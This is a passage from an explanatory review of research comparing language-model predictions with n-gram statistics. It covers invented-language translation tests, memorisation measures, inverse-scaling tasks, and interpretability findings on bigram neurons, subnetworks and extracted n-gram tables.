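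On the first task, every model's answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were. This is easy to achieve, because even repeating the sentences in language A would do it, since they share "Mary", "gjyqazk" and "qto" with the answer. On the digit task, Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on short runs of characters shared with the correct answer. GPT-4o had the next-best median, 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0. Qwen3 with thinking also gave some translations that were exactly right. These are the strongest evidence in the study, because such strings would not be produced by chance.

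### Rare letters and irrelevant verbs

Zimmerman and colleagues also asked for short stories under three conditions. In the first, they asked for an ordinary story. In the second, they listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "px", said that one could build a language from them, and then asked for a story in English. In the third, they asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list.

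| Model | Ordinary story | English story after seeing the list | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three rows cover only the stories, and the last two cover everything the model wrote. Even a story that follows the rule can score well below 100%, because a word like "vfpx" also contains "fp", which isn't on the list.

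Seeing the list had a small effect on the English stories, so exposure to the letter pairs can't explain why those pairs fill the stories in the invented language. But the models can copy from the list, and the request for an English story ends with "in English", which also makes English text the likely continuation. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction determines whether the models copy the pairs, but not that writing the story takes much more than copying.

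A third kind of task works against the statistics of English more directly. The models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw", as in "the dog slept dozed-qw on the floor". In a second version, the extra verb also had to seem random and be unrelated to the first, as in "slept invested-qw". Zimmerman and colleagues compared the vectors of the paired verbs and found them less similar in the second version for every model. To follow this rule, a model has to choose a word because its meaning doesn't fit, and n-gram counts contain no such information. However, the models marked fewer verbs correctly in the second version.

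### Looking up the answers in eight corpora

Zimmerman and colleagues used infini-gram to check whether text in a corpus could have supplied the translations. None of the eight corpora they searched, including OLMo 2's training text, contained the answers or the invented words. The phrase "0 is the space symbol", a paraphrase of one rule, had up to four matches per corpus. The matches they examined came from a manual for embroidery software and a programmer's question about email links.

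They then gave the longest-match model 12 versions of the translation prompts, some with part of the answer already filled in, and recorded the most likely next token in each corpus. For 11 versions, that token wasn't part of the remaining answer in any corpus. For the other, a shortened prompt for the digit task, the most likely token in at least one corpus occurred somewhere in the answer but didn't match its first three characters.

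The longest-match model was almost bound to fail. The longest ending of the first task's answer that occurs in OLMo 2's training text is "tojx.", so the model was predicting from a few characters and ignoring all the instructions. The lookup makes it very unlikely that the models had memorised the translations. We can conclude less from it about count-based methods that can skip tokens or use the prompt. Nguyen's wildcard patterns, for example, might capture the change in word order, but they would still need a source for the ending "-jx".

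Checking the training text for matches is also difficult. Only OLMo 2 has public training text, and its median score on the digit task was 0. The exact translations came from Qwen3, whose training text nobody outside the company can search. During early tests, ChatGPT also seemed to have retained part of a rule from a conversation weeks earlier. Zimmerman and colleagues think it very unlikely that the rules reached the training data of the models they later tested, but they can't rule it out.

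Thinking mode also complicates the comparison. Once Qwen3 has written "gjyqazk-jx" in its intermediate steps, an induction head could copy it into the final answer, so the prediction to explain is the first "-jx" after "gjyqazk", wherever it appears. A lookup that uses only the prompt can't test later steps, which have much more preceding text to match.

A correct translation shows that a model can relate symbols it has never seen together, but it could do so in more than one way. The model might represent Mary's conversation as a past event and then express this in language B. Or it might replace "-qw" with "-jx" according to the instructions, without connecting either to time. Zimmerman and colleagues say they can't identify the mechanism from their results and don't claim to have demonstrated reasoning.

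### Facts, translation and arithmetic

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a model's probabilities on standard tasks follow the frequencies in its training text. They call this distributional memorisation and define it as the rank correlation between the model's probabilities for phrases in the correct answers and the probabilities calculated from corpus counts.

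Their counts are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. They used a neural model to find phrases in the questions and answers with related meanings, then counted how often both occur in the same document:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both phrases in one document) / C(question phrase)

"Capital of Japan" can therefore support "Tokyo" even if the two are several paragraphs apart. The table summarises the results for Pythia models and counts from the Pile.

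| Task | Correlation | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | up to more than 0.35 | rises |
| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge | up to more than 0.25 | falls |
| Exam questions that mainly need reasoning | generally weaker | falls |
| Translation between real languages | not significant | – |
| Maths word problems | not significant | – |

Even for trivia, the rank correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks. With longest-match counts, the correlation was below 0.25, and it fell as models grew, probably because the longest match usually covers only the last few words of the question.

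Wang and colleagues treat low correlation as generalisation, but a model's probabilities can also differ from the counts because the model is bad at the task. The Pythia models solved less than 5% of the maths problems, so their low correlation there isn't evidence that they had learned to reason. Translation is a more plausible case of generalisation. The larger models translated better out of languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, even though their probabilities didn't follow the frequencies of those pairs. They may have learned from the relevant text without reproducing its statistics. But this comparison covers only six languages, which differ in other ways too.

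The longest-match version of the measure also omits some of the most informative cases. If the counts give a token a probability of zero, Wang and colleagues replace the zero with 1, unless every token in the phrase has zero probability. This prevents a single zero from making the whole phrase's probability zero, but tokens without support in the corpus then often don't affect the score.

Another experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite task instructions so that their wording was either more or less common in the training text. On trivia questions, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia answered 28.7% correctly with the common wording and 23.2% with the uncommon one. On maths problems, all five models tested did slightly better with the uncommon wording, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence that reasoning benefits from moving away from the training text, because the two versions may also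 have differed in clarity.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the longest-match correlation on trivia questions during the training of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The correlation rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly while the models kept answering more questions correctly. The later improvement must have come from something these counts don't capture, but that needn't have been anything abstract. Since 72% of the matches were at most four tokens long, a model that had merely learned to use the beginning of the question would show the same pattern.

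### When a familiar phrase leads to the wrong answer

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. One winning entry, Memo Trap, includes a request for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder", the ending of the well-known saying. Most model families got steadily worse with size. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model and worse than random guessing.

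N-gram counts from any corpus with enough copies of the saying would also predict "fonder" from the last few words. Memo Trap is evidence that models sometimes follow a frequent continuation even when the instructions rule it out, and that larger models can be more prone to this. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't count the sayings in any model's training text. They point out that a model might choose the familiar word as the start of a longer, original ending.

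Two other winning tasks show that the problem extends beyond famous phrases. In one, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In every model family, the largest model was more likely than the smallest to answer 3. In the other, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and training on human feedback strengthened this tendency in some families. The sentence may be new, so the models could be following a general preference for correct English rather than a memorised sequence.

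Patterns in the prompt can mislead models in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for alternating letters with an unexpected ending, then begin the sequence with "A, B, A, B, A,". The correct next letter is "A", but counts from the prompt predict "B". Nearly all the larger models answered "B" every time. GPT-4 was one of the few that sometimes answered correctly.

The trend doesn't always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks fell with model size and then rose in the largest models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven tasks showed a continuing decline. But on Memo Trap, the largest of these models improved only slightly and remained below chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes such failures to the wrong answer being more probable as text.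 The tests include no model newer than GPT-4, so they don't show how often 2026 models make these mistakes.

These failures are compatible with the successes on invented languages. No familiar phrase competes with the correct answer in the translation tasks, whereas a very strong one does in Memo Trap. A model may be able to apply a new rule and still follow a common phrase when the two conflict.

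### Why a prediction may differ from the counts

A prediction that differs from the counts may reflect noise, smoothing, error or abstraction. If the cause is noise, the gap should be smaller for contexts with more matches, and averaging the predictions of several training runs should reduce it.

If the language model only smooths the counts, a smoothed n-gram model of the same corpus should match its predictions much more closely than the raw counts do. Smoothing can't explain a confident prediction that no shorter context supports, such as "-jx" after "gjyqazk".

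Errors are easy to recognise when a task has an answer key. In ordinary text, one can compare the average loss of the model with that of smoothed n-gram counts on the tokens where their predictions differ. If they differ because the model is wrong, the model's loss should be higher.

Showing abstraction would require changing the rule and checking whether the prediction changes with it. The endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" can stand for past, present and future in six ways, so one could write six versions of the translation prompt that differ only in how they define language B's endings. Any count based on the last few tokens would predict the same ending in all six versions and be right in two. A model that guessed at random among the three endings would have a 1 in 729 chance of getting all six right.

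The model's training text should be public, and the model should answer without writing out intermediate steps. The test should also include counts from the prompt and patterns with wildcards, but one pattern should be fixed in advance for all six versions so that it can't be chosen after seeing the results.

A model could still pass by replacing one ending with another, without any notion of tense. A test for this could ask it to translate an English sentence such as "Mary slept", given only the root of the verb in language B. The verb would have no ending to replace, so the model would have to recognise the past tense to choose the right ending.

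## Looking for n-gram computation inside the model

The tests so far compare predictions, so they can't establish whether a network computes n-gram statistics or arrives at similar predictions in another way. To find out, researchers have to examine and change the network's parameters and internal vectors. They have found parts of language models that respond to particular n-grams, and parts that predict like a bigram model when isolated. It is less clear how much these parts contribute to the model's ordinary predictions.

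### What very small transformers can learn

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. A model without it has to predict the next token from the current one alone, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021.

The derivation uses the softmax formula from the section on exact contexts, which computes each token's probability from the context's vector h. Without attention, h depends only on the current token c, so all contexts that end in c get the same prediction. As with any single context, the average loss over them is lowest when the prediction matches the counts, so the best probability for token t is q(t | c), the share of c's occurrences that t followed. This is the bigram probability. Trained on the four-line corpus, such a model would continue "the tired dog slept on the" with "dog". If the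 vectors have too few dimensions to express all the bigram probabilities, the model learns the nearest ones it can. Adding feed-forward layers doesn't change the argument, because they process each position separately.

One attention layer lets earlier tokens contribute. For a single attention head, and ignoring word order, the score of t is

score(t) = D(c, t) + Σ a(c, s) V(s, t)

where the sum runs over the tokens s in the context. D(c, t) is the bigram term, which depends only on the current token and the next one. The attention weight a(c, s) determines how much c takes from s, and V(s, t) is how much s then raises the score of t. Each term in the sum links an earlier token, the current token and the next one, and this link is a skip-trigram. In "London is the biggest city in", the skip-trigram "London … in → England" can raise the score of "England", however many words lie in between.

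A table of counts has a separate entry for each skip-trigram, but a single head can't store them independently, because V(s, t) doesn't depend on the current token. If both "into" and "for" attend to "took", the head can learn "took … into → account" and "took … for → granted", but it then also raises "granted" after "into" and "account" after "for". The bigram term can offset this by lowering "granted" after every "into".

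### What training writes into the weights first

The slope formula in the section on training suggests that the bigram term should form before anything else. At the start, the model gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. Each training step of size η therefore changes the score of t after c by about

η P(c) [q(t | c) − 1/V]

where P(c) is the frequency of c. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, prove that this also holds for transformers with several attention layers but no feed-forward layers. After s steps, the output weights are about s times this amount.

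The attention layers change much more slowly. Let x = sη, the number of training steps times the step size. The output weights grow in proportion to x, the weights that determine what a token contributes grow roughly as x²/2, and those that determine where attention goes grow roughly as x⁴/8. If x is 0.01, these factors are 0.01, 0.00005 and about one billionth. Each factor multiplies a different corpus statistic, so the factors alone don't give the exact ratio between the weights, but they explain why a network would use the previous word before it learns which other words to attend to.

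The proof covers only the very beginning of training. For sequences of 2,048 tokens, x can't exceed about 0.014, so the bigram term can make one token at most about 1.5% more likely than another. Im and colleagues report that the weights of a trained attention-only model still resemble their formulas after this stage.

### Neurons that respond to n-grams

In the OPT models, a family of public language models, each neuron in a feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the current vector. If the sum is positive, the neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by that sum and adds the product to the current vector. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Comparing the neuron's fixed vector with each token's output vector shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

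In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded when neurons were active as OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters processed over 5 million tokens of text. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of at most five tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of the network. No single layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together had detectors for over 10,000.

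Most of these neurons detect variants of one word. For example, one responds to "weather" and "Weather", with or without a leading space. It raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", much as a row in a bigram table would, but it also lowers the score of "weather". Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. A bigram table doesn't need this step, but a transformer has to remove the current token because its vector starts out representing that token and must end up representing the next one.

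Voita and colleagues also found neurons that detect trigrams, using the same 95% thresholds but allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. But the 350-million-parameter model, which unlike the others normalises its vectors after each attention or feed-forward block, lacked this pattern of specialised neurons. A transformer therefore doesn't need a dedicated neuron for each common token or phrase, and the absence of such neurons doesn't show that it lacks n-gram information.

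Michaelov and colleagues cite these neurons as evidence that transformers still calculate n-gram probabilities. The neurons detect n-grams, but calculating a probability also requires estimating how often each possible next token follows the n-gram. Voita and colleagues examined which tokens the neurons promote, but did not compare the strength of the effect with corpus frequencies. The model also adds each neuron's contribution to many others before it makes a prediction.

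### Bigram subnetworks

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen looked for a part of the model that produces complete bigram predictions. They froze the parameters of Pythia and GPT-2 models and gave each parameter a multiplier between 0 and 1, except for the token vectors and the parameters that normalise them. They then trained only the multipliers to bring the model's predictions close to the bigram distribution. A penalty favoured small multipliers, and the procedure gradually forced each one to 0 or 1. The parameters with a multiplier of 1 form the subnetwork.

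In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters produced log-probabilities that correlated at 0.959 with bigram log-probabilities, compared with 0.632 for the full model. In models of all sizes tested, the correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million parameters. The largest share of the subnetwork's parameters was in the first feed-forward layer.

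Bigram subnetworks persist long after the full model starts using longer contexts to make predictions. In the same Pythia model, the subnetworks resembled bigrams most closely at about step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model did. Subnetworks with 500,000 parameters had an estimated correlation of 0.949 at that step and 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may later adapt some of these parameters for more complex predictions.

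Finding such a subnetwork doesn't prove that the model learned one, because the search can choose from hundreds of millions of parameters. The table shows the correlation with bigrams when the search had no penalty and typically kept about half of the parameters.

| Network | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 1 billion | GPT-2 small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
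| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a random network | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of a random network with trained token vectors | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained token vectors alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

A random network with trained token vectors contains bigram subnetworks that are about as good as those in a fully trained model. Much of the necessary information must therefore be in the token vectors, and the search can assemble the rest from untrained parameters. The token vectors alone don't give good bigram predictions, so large transformers don't simply contain the attention-free model derived above.

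Removing the subnetwork from a trained model provides better evidence that it matters. Without it, the models repeated a single token, such as a line break. Removing as many random parameters from each part of the network had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also pruned the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to a small set of parameters chosen to reproduce the full model's predictions as closely as possible. This set contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance. When they pruned the models heavily, the remaining parameters produced predictions closer to bigram predictions than to the original model's.

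These parameters are clearly important, but removing them causes damage that is too general to show that their role is to predict bigrams. For every prediction, the model has to turn a vector for the current token into one for the next token, and much of this happens in the first layer. In GPT-2 large, the typical rotation needed to reach the final vectors fell from 70.5 degrees before that layer to 46.3 degrees after it. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this change, and removing them probably disrupts it for all later layers. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at an intermediate stage and then refines it.

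### Reading n-gram tables from the weights

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extract n-gram tables without a search or any text. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If every layer were linear, multiplying out the layers would give a separate contribution for each path through the network. Real layers aren't linear, so the method uses approximations related to Taylor series, which leave a remainder.

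Chen and colleagues build a bigram table by keeping only the paths that bypass the attention layers and calculating the output for every token in the vocabulary. Paths through a single attention head give trigrams and skip-trigrams. For example, one head in OLMo-7B links "for" and "use" to "purposes".

At the start of OLMo-7B's training, the strongest bigrams were nonsense such as "ICUirling". By about step 200,000 the top ten had mostly settled and included "at least". The score for "make sure" was still rising at the end, after 555,000 steps. Like the subnetworks, these tables suggest that a model keeps learning bigrams long after its predictions have stopped resembling them.

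A table can also stay nearly the same while the model's behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which further training had made less offensive. On a standard test, the original had a toxicity score of 21.25 and the chat version scored 0. But the extracted tables gave toxic word pairs almost the same probability, 0.03445 for the original and 0.03377 for the chat version. When prompts were explicit enough, the chat version produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

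Some of the extracted n-grams have very little effect on predictions. Removing the head behind "for use purposes" lowered the relevant score by 0.0019, which reduces the odds by about 0.2%. Removing one feed-forward layer from Llama 2 lowered the score for the ending "-ing" by 9.69, which divides the odds by about 16,000. Other paths may compensate for a missing head, so a small effect doesn't prove the rule is wrong. But we can't infer from an n-gram's presence in the weights how much the model relies on it. The expansions may also leave a large remainder, and Chen and colleagues say they aren't meant to approximate the whole network.

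### Rules from attention features

The rules that Friedman and colleagues extract, such as the earlier one about Canadian cities, resemble skip-trigrams but can refer to categories. To find them, the researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vectors as sums of a few features. A feature may correspond to one word or a group of words. For each feature in an attention head's output, the researchers look for pairs of input features that activate it, one at the current position and one earlier in the text.

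They tested this on GPT-2 small with 100 features per head. The rules had to distinguish passages where a feature was most active from passages where it was inactive. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. The test left out passages where a feature was moderately active, which are probably harder to classify.

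Some features also depend on certain words being absent. For example, one feature marks the end of a web address, following the rule "`://` … `com`", but "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. Such exceptions arise because attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose "speaks" attends to "Vancouver" with a strength of 8 and to all other words with a combined strength of 2. "Vancouver" then gets 8/10 of the attention and raises the score of "English". If the text also contains "Montreal", with a strength of 30, the share for "Vancouver" drops to 8/40. A second "Vancouver" would raise that share to 16/48, so the result can depend on how often each word occurs.

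Friedman and colleagues confirmed this effect by adding one to four copies of a suppressing word to the beginning of a text. Each added copy weakened the feature further. They give inconsistent figures for how common such exceptions are in the first layer, ranging from over a quarter of the features to over a third. Either way, lists of patterns based only on which words are present, including Nguyen's fitted rules, will often be incomplete.

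### Fitted rules and rules from the mechanism

A fitted rule gives a full next-token distribution, so researchers can measure how close it is to the model's, but the match may be a coincidence. An extracted rule comes from the weights, before anyone has seen the prediction, and researchers can test it by changing the part of the network that implements it. However, it describes only one contribution to the prediction, and other parts of the network may strengthen or cancel that contribution.

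Researchers could use each approach to check the other. If `. * loved to` fits a prediction, a head might attend from "to" to "loved" and raise the score of "play". If so, disabling that head should lower the probability of "play" after "loved to", and have less effect after "wanted to". A stricter test would add up all the extracted rules and measure the total variation distance between the result and the model's prediction. Friedman and colleagues leave to future work how the rules of different heads and layers combine.

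### Can a transformer be an n-gram model?

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. In one construction, n−1 attention heads each copy one of the last n−1 tokens, and the output layer gives the next-token probabilities for that combination. Another construction uses n−1 layers instead of n−1 heads. The proof assumes that a head can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, which the softmax attention in most language models can't do.

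The theorem doesn't limit how large the network must be. If the probabilities for different contexts are unrelated, the network needs about as many parameters as there are probabilities in the table it replaces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a trigram model has 2.5 billion possible contexts, each with its own list of 50,000 probabilities. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these parameters.

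Svete and colleagues tested this by training transformers on 50,000 strings from each of many random n-gram models. In some of these n-gram models, the probabilities for each context were unrelated to those for any other. In others, the probabilities came from vectors that different contexts shared, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The table gives the average KL divergence over whole strings between the true model and the trained one. The neural n-gram model is a feed-forward network that takes only the last n−1 symbols as input.

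| Probabilities | n | Number of symbols | Best count-based method | Neural n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Unrelated | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared vectors | 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared vectors | 4 | 256 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Shared vectors | 8 | 256 | 67.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Shared vectors | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

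When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, counting did much better than the transformer. With eight symbols, there are only 8^5, or 32,768, possible contexts, so most of them appear often enough for counting to work well. With sixteen symbols, there are over a million, and counting becomes much less accurate. The transformer did badly in both cases because what it learns about one context affects its predictions for others, which doesn't help when the contexts are unrelated.

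With shared vectors, the transformer did much better than counting when n was 8 or 12, though not in the smaller tests. The neural n-gram model did even better because it had the right context length built in. Transformers with more layers or heads learned more accurately, and attention that could assign weights of exactly zero helped slightly.

These results make it less plausible that a transformer simply stores a table of n-gram probabilities. If it did, it should learn a table of unrelated probabilities as easily as any other table of the same size. The close match between its predictions and n-gram counts on ordinary text may therefore depend on regularities in language, such as "tired dog" and "sleepy dog" having similar continuations. However, the experiments used small artificial vocabularies, and larger transformers with more training might memorise unrelated probabilities better.

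### Why every finite-context model is formally an n-gram model

A transformer's finite context makes it a Markov model with a very long memory. It is also an n-gram model as Svete and Cotterell define the term, because their definition requires only that the next token's probability depend on nothing before the previous n−1 tokens. With a context limit of 2,048 tokens, n is 2,049. In principle, one could run the model on every possible context, padding shorter ones with a start marker, and replace the model with a table of its predictions.

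With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table would have 50,000^2,048 rows, or about 10^9,623. The Pile could supply counts for at most 383 billion of them. Filling in the probabilities for the other rows would require running the network. The table would therefore record the model's predictions without explaining how the model computes them.

The same argument applies to an untrained network, or to a program that adds up all the numbers in its input, provided the input has a maximum length. One could write down the sum for every possible input, but that doesn't mean the program works by looking up sums. Calling a language model an n-gram model is informative only if n is small or the probabilities come from counts in a corpus.
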